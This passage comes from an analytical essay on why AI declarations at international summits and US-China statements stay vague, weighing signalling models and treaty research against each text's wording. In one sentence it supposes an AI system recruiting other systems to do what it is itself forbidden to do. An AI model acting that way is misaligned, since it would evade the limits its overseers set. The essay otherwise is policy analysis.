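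None of this was in the New Delhi text, which doesn't contain the words "sustainable", "inclusive" or "governance". On February 20, 2026, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). The next day, his government endorsed the text. The endorsement, which Brookings calls noteworthy after Paris, is quite consistent with the US decision there, because Washington was willing to sign a text that gave no international body a role.

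The Paris refusal therefore revealed very little about American plans for AI, though it did reveal something about American attitudes to international organizations. The statement included no call to limit models or weapons, and a government that intended to be extremely careful with AI could have refused it for the same reasons.

### Refusals over military AI

China's refusal to endorse the Blueprint for Action in 2024 is more informative, because it concerned a particular restraint. The Blueprint called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* identifies this as China's main objection. Yet two months later in Lima, Xi and Biden affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

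The difference in wording may explain this. "All actions" could include assessing an early-warning signal or choosing targets, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision. China may have wanted to keep the option to use software in the earlier steps. It could also have objected to the forum, or preferred to make the concession directly to Washington.

Suppose Washington thought there was a 50 percent chance that China wanted software in those earlier steps. If China would refuse the Blueprint 90 percent of the time if it wanted this and 40 percent of the time if it didn't, the refusal would raise Washington's estimate to 69 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the refusal could matter more than the Lima sentence, which China could easily accept either way.

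The 2026 Pathways had no nuclear clause, and China still didn't join. RSIS found the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on how they use their arsenals. All of these states abstained or voted against a 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. But this reluctance can't be the whole explanation, since the United States, Britain and France had all endorsed the nuclear clause in the Blueprint. They seem willing to accept a clause at a summit that they wouldn't support in the General Assembly.

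China's official account of the A Coruña summit, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, calls for weapon systems that "always remain under human control" but doesn't explain why China declined to join the declaration. Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, said China declined because it doubted vague principles such as "responsible use", thought the text might entrench Western dominance, and needed freedom to develop its own military AI while it was catching up. Jin also considered the text too weak to be worth signing.

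These reasons are hard to reconcile, because a text too weak to matter wouldn't take away China's freedom to develop weapons. The wish for freedom is more believable, because it makes China look less cautious than its official account does. But Jin was a journalist interpreting the decision, not an official announcing it.

The United States had changed its policy before the summit. According to Just Security, the country voted in October 2025 against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported, arguing that the resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". In January 2026, its new military AI strategy replaced references to responsible AI with "any lawful use". The United States had signed a text with a nuclear clause in 2024 but refused one without it in 2026, so the change of administration explains the refusal better than the wording does.

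Many smaller states also held back. Of the 85 countries at A Coruña, 50 hadn't signed when the summit ended. Delegates told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that tensions between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitate. Horowitz and Kahn similarly argue in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that countries unsure of their relations with the great powers are reluctant to sign principles those powers might oppose. For these governments, signing risked straining relations with more powerful states, a risk that had little to do with their own plans for AI.

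Yasmin Afina, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. The full text in REAIM (2026) is more practical than the earlier ones, with sections on training, testing and records of what systems do. It also has many qualifiers that leave states room to opt out, such as "as appropriate" and "where consistent with national security". The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the governments' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each wants responsible limits but fears being the only one to accept them. A costless text wouldn't create that problem, so his remark makes sense only if governments expect signing to make some later decision harder, perhaps because their own lawyers, officers or voters will hold them to it.

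### More signatories and more rivals

The texts with the most signatories look less precise. If a clear element scores two points, a partial one scores one and a missing one scores zero, the political declaration and the Pathways each score six out of eight, while the New Delhi text scores one. Across the eight texts, the correlation between the number of signatories and the score is about −0.65, counting 50 signatories for the Call to Action and 60 for the Blueprint.

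Almost all of that correlation comes from New Delhi. Without it, the correlation is about −0.09, which is close to zero. The Seoul statement had the fewest signatories but scores only four, the same as the Blueprint, which had more than twice as many. The nuclear clause moved in the opposite direction, since it disappeared from a declaration with 47 endorsers and returned in one with more than 60.

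The four texts that China signed average 3.25 points, and the four it didn't sign average 5. But China apparently stayed out of the Blueprint because of one of its more definite clauses. If precise wording drives rivals away, texts without rivals will be more precise even if a rival's presence has no effect on the drafting.

Comparing texts from the same summit removes some of these differences, but the results are mixed. At Bletchley, ten countries and the EU issued a separate statement with ten AI companies, without China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names those companies, so it is clearer than the main declaration about who should be involved, but the participants only "recognised the importance" of working together. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) gives the text of a declaration that the leaders of the same ten countries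 and the EU signed at Seoul. Yet it was the larger group of ministers that promised, the following day, to set risk thresholds.

Eight texts are far too few to separate these influences, and they aren't independent. Many governments signed several of them, later texts built on earlier ones, and the hosts chose different themes. The US government also changed between Seoul and Paris, just when the civilian texts lost most of their language about danger. Scoring a few cells differently, or choosing another clause as the most specific, could noticeably change the correlation.

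Successive drafts would be better evidence, because they show which words negotiators removed and who was still expected to sign. For New Delhi, the February 10 revised draft circulated in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) left the number of endorsing countries blank but was already almost identical to the final text, so whatever made the declaration so weak happened before the last nine days. An earlier draft with firmer language, and a record of who objected to it, would be much more informative than the list of 91 endorsers.

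## Why AI declarations are vague: competing explanations

A government's promise to keep AI "under human control" is imprecise in a different way from the messages in the Crawford–Sobel model. Those messages cover wide ranges, but both sides know exactly where each range ends. With a bias of 0.15, Washington can say only whether the danger is above or below 0.20, so a danger of 0.21 clearly belongs in the upper range. No such line separates military decisions that are under human control from those that aren't. Bias can explain why a government would hold back detail, but explaining why it uses words without clear boundaries takes a further argument. Several other explanations for the vagueness don't require bias.

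### Coarse, vague and ambiguous wording

A coarse statement covers a wide range with clear boundaries. For example, a promise to report any training run on more than 100,000 chips covers very different projects but leaves no doubt about which ones count. A vague statement has borderline cases, as with Bessent's "major" military operation. An ambiguous statement has several distinct readings, as with "super intelligence", which can mean all AI or only systems that surpass people.

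"Human control" is both ambiguous and vague. It is ambiguous because it could mean that a person makes each decision, can veto it, or can switch the system off. It is vague because none of these meanings has a sharp boundary. Suppose software proposes a strike, and an officer who has an hour to consider it is in control. Taking away one second surely can't change that, but after 3,600 such steps the officer has no time at all. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, and *Why is Language Vague?* (Lipman, 2025) illustrates it with the word "tall".

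Lanius writes in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?* that most arguments for the value of vagueness work only if one confuses it with generality. He still thinks vagueness has a use in law, and his example is the US Supreme Court's phrase "with all deliberate speed" in the school segregation case *Brown v. Board of Education*. A five-year deadline would also have left a lot of freedom, but it would have been general rather than vague, because everyone would have known when it ran out.

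### Why vague words are a puzzle

Lipman considers a speaker and a listener who want exactly the same thing. He treats a word as vague if the speaker uses it unpredictably, so that the listener can't tell which cases it covers. He proves that such a language can't do better than the best precise language with the same number of words. Using words unpredictably amounts to choosing at random among precise languages, and the average result can't beat the best of them.

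In his example, someone has to describe Mr. X to a driver who is meeting him at an airport. Two other people are waiting, and the speaker can say only "tall" or "short." The driver can see who is taller than whom but can approach only one person. The speaker should say "tall" when Mr. X is above the median height and "short" otherwise. The driver then approaches the tallest or the shortest person and is right 58 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a random guess. If the speaker instead uses the words vaguely, saying "tall" 90 percent of the time for someone taller than 90 percent of people, 60 percent of the time for someone taller than 60 percent, and so on, the driver's success rate falls to 50 percent.

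The usual defenses of vague words don't solve this problem. If the speaker can't measure height exactly, the best language still has a sharp cutoff, based on whatever measurements he has. If "tall" means something different for newborns and basketball players, each setting can have its own cutoff. Likewise, engineers can't measure the danger of an AI system exactly, but governments could still agree to act on a particular test score, and they could set different rules for drones and missile launches.

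Lipman thinks vague words obviously help and that the models leave something out, though he isn't sure what. One possibility is that people can't foresee every case, which is why contracts ask for "appropriate care" instead of listing every duty. Égré and Spector (2024) argue in *Explaining vague language* that vague words can be strictly more informative than precise ones. Lipman replies that this depends on speakers finding it hard to state exact probabilities. That condition seems reasonable for diplomats, who rarely express probabilities as numbers.

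Lipman assumes that the two sides' interests are identical, so his proof doesn't cover rivals. But conflicting interests don't produce vague words in the Crawford–Sobel model either. The sender in that model is indifferent between two messages only when the truth falls exactly on the boundary between the ranges they cover, so it has almost no reason to choose its words unpredictably.

### Blurred words between rivals

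In *Intentional Vagueness* (2008; final version 2014), Blume and Board assume that language is already imprecise. The sender picks a message, and the receiver's interpretation varies randomly around it. In the simplest version, the danger is either 0 or 1.

Suppose Beijing sees a 75 percent chance that the danger is 1, Washington's bias is 0.5, and interpretations have a standard deviation of 0.5. If Washington has found danger, it sends the most alarming message available, 1. If it has found none, it sends 0.26 in equilibrium, even though 0 would be clearest. Beijing then sometimes mistakes the reassurance for an alarm and slows down by 0.5 on average, which is the slowdown Washington wants when it has found no danger.

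Blume and Board call this intentional vagueness, because the sender had a clearer message available and didn't use it. If the bias is small enough, the sender is as clear as it can be. Above that level, more bias makes the sender more intentionally vague, at least in equilibria that re-form after a small disturbance. The relationship is less simple when there are more than two levels of danger, because changing one message changes how the receiver interprets the others.

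Blurred words can even make communication possible, as noise does in *Noisy talk*, their earlier paper with Kawamura. If every word were perfectly clear and the bias were 0.6, Washington would raise the alarm even if it had found no danger, because the 0.6 it wants is closer to 1 than to 0. With blurred words, some information gets through as long as the bias is below 0.75.

Blume and Board explain why a government would choose the vaguer of two phrases when it talks to a rival. But they assume that language is already vague, so they don't explain why two governments that can specify 10 million metric tons of coal leave "control" undefined. In a later model that Lipman describes, Blume and Board assume that the listener doesn't know which words the speaker has available. Beijing is in a similar position. It can't tell whether Bessent said "involved" because of American plans or because officials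 in Washington hadn't agreed on anything firmer.

### Explanations that don't need bias

AI declarations may be vague because nobody yet knows what to write. If Lipman is right, uncertainty about how dangerous AI is can't fully explain this, since governments could set a precise limit on anything they can measure. The difficulty would have to come from situations the drafters can't imagine. For example, a rule written around chatbots might miss a system that recruits other systems to do what it is forbidden to do itself. If this explanation is correct, close allies would write texts as vague as those between rivals, and the wording would become more precise as engineers learn more.

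Another explanation is compromise. *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* (Koremenos and Hong, 2012) examined a random sample of 234 international agreements. Coders judged 39 percent of the human rights agreements to be somewhat or very vague, compared with 19 percent of the security agreements and 2 percent of the economic ones. Koremenos and Hong think the difference depends on how much harm it does when states read a text differently. If one state counts everyone under 18 as a child and another everyone under 15, both still prefer a treaty against child labor to no treaty. But if two superpowers promised only to "reduce ballistic weapons", the one that cut more could end up worse off than with no agreement.

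When a loose reading does little damage, vague wording helps states that disagree about details. The American Convention on Human Rights protects life "in general, from the moment of conception". The drafters added "in general" because 12 of the 23 member states allowed abortion in some cases. A text should contain more such phrases when more governments have to approve it and when those governments differ more.

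Such compromises may achieve very little. Linos and Pegram (2016) studied the 1991 Paris Principles, a non-binding text on national human rights institutions, in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*. The case is useful because governments had almost no opportunity to dilute the wording, so the loosely worded parts weren't simply the controversial ones. Across 107 countries, democracies and authoritarian states both followed the firm terms closely, but authoritarian states ignored the loosely worded tasks or put less effort into them. In a shorter account, Linos and Pegram warn that weak recommendations may undercut their supporters' goals. If firm words can change what states do even in a non-binding text, governments have good reason to care about the wording of AI declarations.

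A government may also make a vague promise to keep its options open, since it may not know which military uses of AI it will want in three years. But a specific promise can also leave a government flexible. Eisenhower's 1958 offer to suspend nuclear tests was specific, but it committed him to little because it covered only a year and lapsed if the Soviet Union resumed testing. Koremenos and Hong discuss reservations, which exempt a state from a particular clause of a treaty. A government that mainly wants flexibility should be willing to make precise promises if it can get out of them.

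A related motive for vague wording is to avoid getting caught breaking a commitment. Koremenos and Hong quote the political scientist Beth Simmons, who wrote that "precision reduces the plausible deniability of violation". A government with this motive needs vague wording only where others could detect a breach, and can be precise about things that nobody can check.

Secrecy about capabilities works differently. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström 2008) models a small power that may or may not have advanced weapons and can refuse to let inspectors in. Its main example is Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage an attack. In the model, doubt protects an unarmed state and gives it less reason to arm, which can also benefit the big power.

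Baliga and Sjöström use "ambiguity" to mean refusing inspections. The closest equivalent in AI is a government that makes exact promises about its conduct but won't disclose its test results, computing power or accidents. Their model has a small power facing a big one, which is a poor match for China and the United States. They also describe an earlier model by Joel Sobel, in which weak countries benefit from doubt and strong ones dislike it. By that logic, the country behind in AI should be more secretive.

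Finally, governments speak to several audiences at once. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, give a simple condition for when an honest public statement is possible. Whatever the truth is, the speaker's gains and losses from telling it instead of lying must add up to at least zero across all the audiences.

Suppose a president may or may not be willing to accept limits on AI in nuclear command. In private talks with Beijing, telling the truth raises his payoff by 2 either way, so he can be honest. Voters at home dislike limits, so admitting that he would accept them lowers his payoff by 3, while truthfully ruling them out raises it by 1. In public, where both audiences hear him, telling the truth would leave a willing president 1 worse off. He would therefore rule out limits whether or not he was willing to accept them, and Beijing would learn nothing from his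 statement. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that a summit with only public statements might produce nothing but "vacuous posturing".

They also describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Each candidate stays with the firm as long as she has a reasonable chance of promotion, but the loser leaves if the boss announces his choice. A boss who wants to keep both therefore says nothing. A president who wants the support of both AI companies and safety campaigners has a similar reason not to define "minimum guardrails".

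### What each explanation predicts

Most of these explanations predict some vagueness, so a vague text alone is not evidence for any one of them. They differ on where the vagueness should appear.

| Explanation | Prediction that sets it apart | AI record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | When terms are equally easy to define, wording is more precise where interests are closer | Fits nuclear use, but not the incident channel |
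| Undefined terms | Allies are as vague as rivals, and wording sharpens as the science matures | Mixed on allies; wrong on timing |
| Compromise | Joint texts are vaguer than one government's own statements, and get vaguer with more signatories | Mostly wrong |
| Keeping options open | Promises are precise if they expire or allow withdrawal | No such promises to examine |
| Avoiding proof of a breach | Wording is most precise where nobody can check | Fits promises of restraint, but not meeting dates |
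| Hiding capabilities | States are exact about conduct but silent about capabilities, especially the state that is behind | Partly fits |
| Several audiences | Private texts are more precise than public ones | Private texts are closed |

The need to agree on a text can't be the main reason for the vagueness if officials are at least as vague on their own, and they seem to be. On the eight-point scale used for the multilateral texts, the four statements that Bessent, Trump and Xi made individually average only 2.75, though none needed a rival's approval. The three items that both Washington and Beijing published (the Lima sentence, the dialogue and the incident channel) average about 4, and the eight multilateral texts average 4.1, although some have dozens of signatories. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the individual statements were mostly spoken remarks, which tend to be looser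 than drafted texts.

The undefined-terms explanation does not fit the timing well. The civilian declarations score 4 at Bletchley, 4 at Seoul, 3 in Paris and 1 in New Delhi, so they became less precise while researchers were learning more about AI. The military texts score 5, 6, 4 and 6, with no clear trend. American and Chinese officials also switched from saying "control" to saying "involved" between 2024 and 2026, though no scientific discovery required that change. Only the Chinese rules for domestic developers became more specific over those years.

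The evidence from allies favors this explanation more. The separate statement that ten countries and the EU issued at Bletchley, without China, was barely more definite than the larger group's. But the American-led declaration on military AI, which China also did not join, scores 6. Allies also compete for AI business, so their vague texts don't prove that bias is irrelevant.

Some evidence suggests that governments are most exact where nobody can check. The Lima sentence names a decision inside a command system that outsiders can't see. The political declaration specifies an audit but leaves it to each state's own defense staff. The nuclear powers' 2022 claim about where their missiles were aimed was also specific and impossible to check. But the most exact AI commitment between Washington and Beijing is the date of a meeting, which anyone can check. Missing a meeting is much less embarrassing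 than breaking a promise about weapons, so governments may worry about others proving a breach only when the breach would be serious.

The September texts let each government decide which accidents to disclose, as one would expect if both had something to hide. Bessent spoke of exchanging testing practices, which would reveal less than exchanging results. The American side made this offer, which is consistent with the leading state having less to fear from disclosure, but one speech is very weak evidence.

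The prediction about private texts can't be tested until the archives open. Katagiri and Min found that private Soviet messages about Berlin were more precise than public ones, which gives the prediction some support, but nobody outside the two governments knows whether the same is true of their AI talks.

### Nuclear use and frontier development

The best case for the bias explanation is the contrast between nuclear use and the development of frontier systems. The two governments probably have similar interests on nuclear use, and their published sentence on it covers one identifiable decision and every weapon. They have published no limit on how fast to build frontier systems, where their interests are probably much further apart. The nearest things to one are Trump's undefined "minimum guardrails" and a channel for undefined incidents.

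The scores differ less than the contrast suggests. The Lima sentence gets 4 points, the guardrails remark 1 and the channel 3, but Xi's general call for human control also gets 4. Among the multilateral texts, the nuclear clause in the Blueprint for Action scores no higher than the frontier commitments at Bletchley and Seoul. The contrast therefore depends on judging that naming one decision deserves more credit than the scale gives it. That judgment is reasonable, but someone who doubts the bias explanation need not share it.

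At least two other explanations fit this contrast equally well. One is that some terms are undefined, since engineers have no agreed definition of a dangerous model, while armed forces have had procedures for ordering a nuclear launch for decades. The other is that states fear getting caught breaking a promise, and a very large data center is easier to detect than a change in who approves a launch.

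Koremenos and Hong's argument also suggests that the two governments disagree about substance as well as wording. If China reads "control" more loosely than the United States does, Americans are no worse off than they would be without the Lima sentence. But if both promised to develop frontier systems "prudently", whichever took the word more seriously would fall behind. A limit on frontier development would therefore have to be exact to be worth having, and the two governments have not agreed to one.

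Separating these explanations requires issues on which they make different predictions. A cap on the number of chips in a training run would be easy to define, but the two governments' interests clash sharply over it. If undefined terms were the main obstacle, such a cap should be among the easier things to put in writing. No joint American and Chinese text contains one, which supports the bias explanation. It also supports the explanation based on fear of getting caught, because a rival might be able to detect some violations, so this case doesn't clearly separate those two explanations.

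The governments' interests in accident reports are fairly close, and they have a workable definition of an incident. The bias explanation therefore predicts a fairly exact text, but they published a vague one. Secrecy is a better explanation, because reports can expose weak security. The drafters may also have been in a hurry and left the details for later, in which case a more exact text should follow.

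### What would count against the bias explanation

Nobody can observe the bias between two governments directly. A supporter of the model can therefore treat a precise text as evidence of a small bias and a vague text as evidence of a large one, and no text can prove them wrong. They could also cite whichever model fit, whether alarms turned out to be vaguer than reassurances or the reverse. In Crawford and Sobel's model, alarms are the vaguer messages when the sender wants more caution. In Blume and Board's example with two levels of danger, the government with reassuring news uses vaguer language.

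This objection is fair, and researchers can answer it only by estimating the bias and choosing the model before they look at the wording. They would have to estimate bias from other evidence, such as chip rules, spending or an anonymous survey of officials. They could then ask a separate group of engineers how easy each issue is to define, and have coders who had seen neither the bias evidence nor the engineers' answers score the texts for precision. If precision depended on how easily engineers could define the terms, and bias explained none of the remaining variation, the bias explanation would have failed.

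A change in one condition but not the other would be just as useful. Suppose American and Chinese engineers agreed on how to identify a dangerous training run, and the two governments then published an exact limit while their rivalry over chips remained just as bitter. The lack of agreed definitions would then have been the obstacle, and bias would have mattered much less than the model implies. If the governments instead settled their dispute over chips and their statements became more precise within months, without any new definitions, the evidence would favor bias as the explanation.

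Drafting records could also count against it. If the private drafts on frontier systems were exact, and officials made them vaguer only before publication, the most likely reason would be the audience at home.
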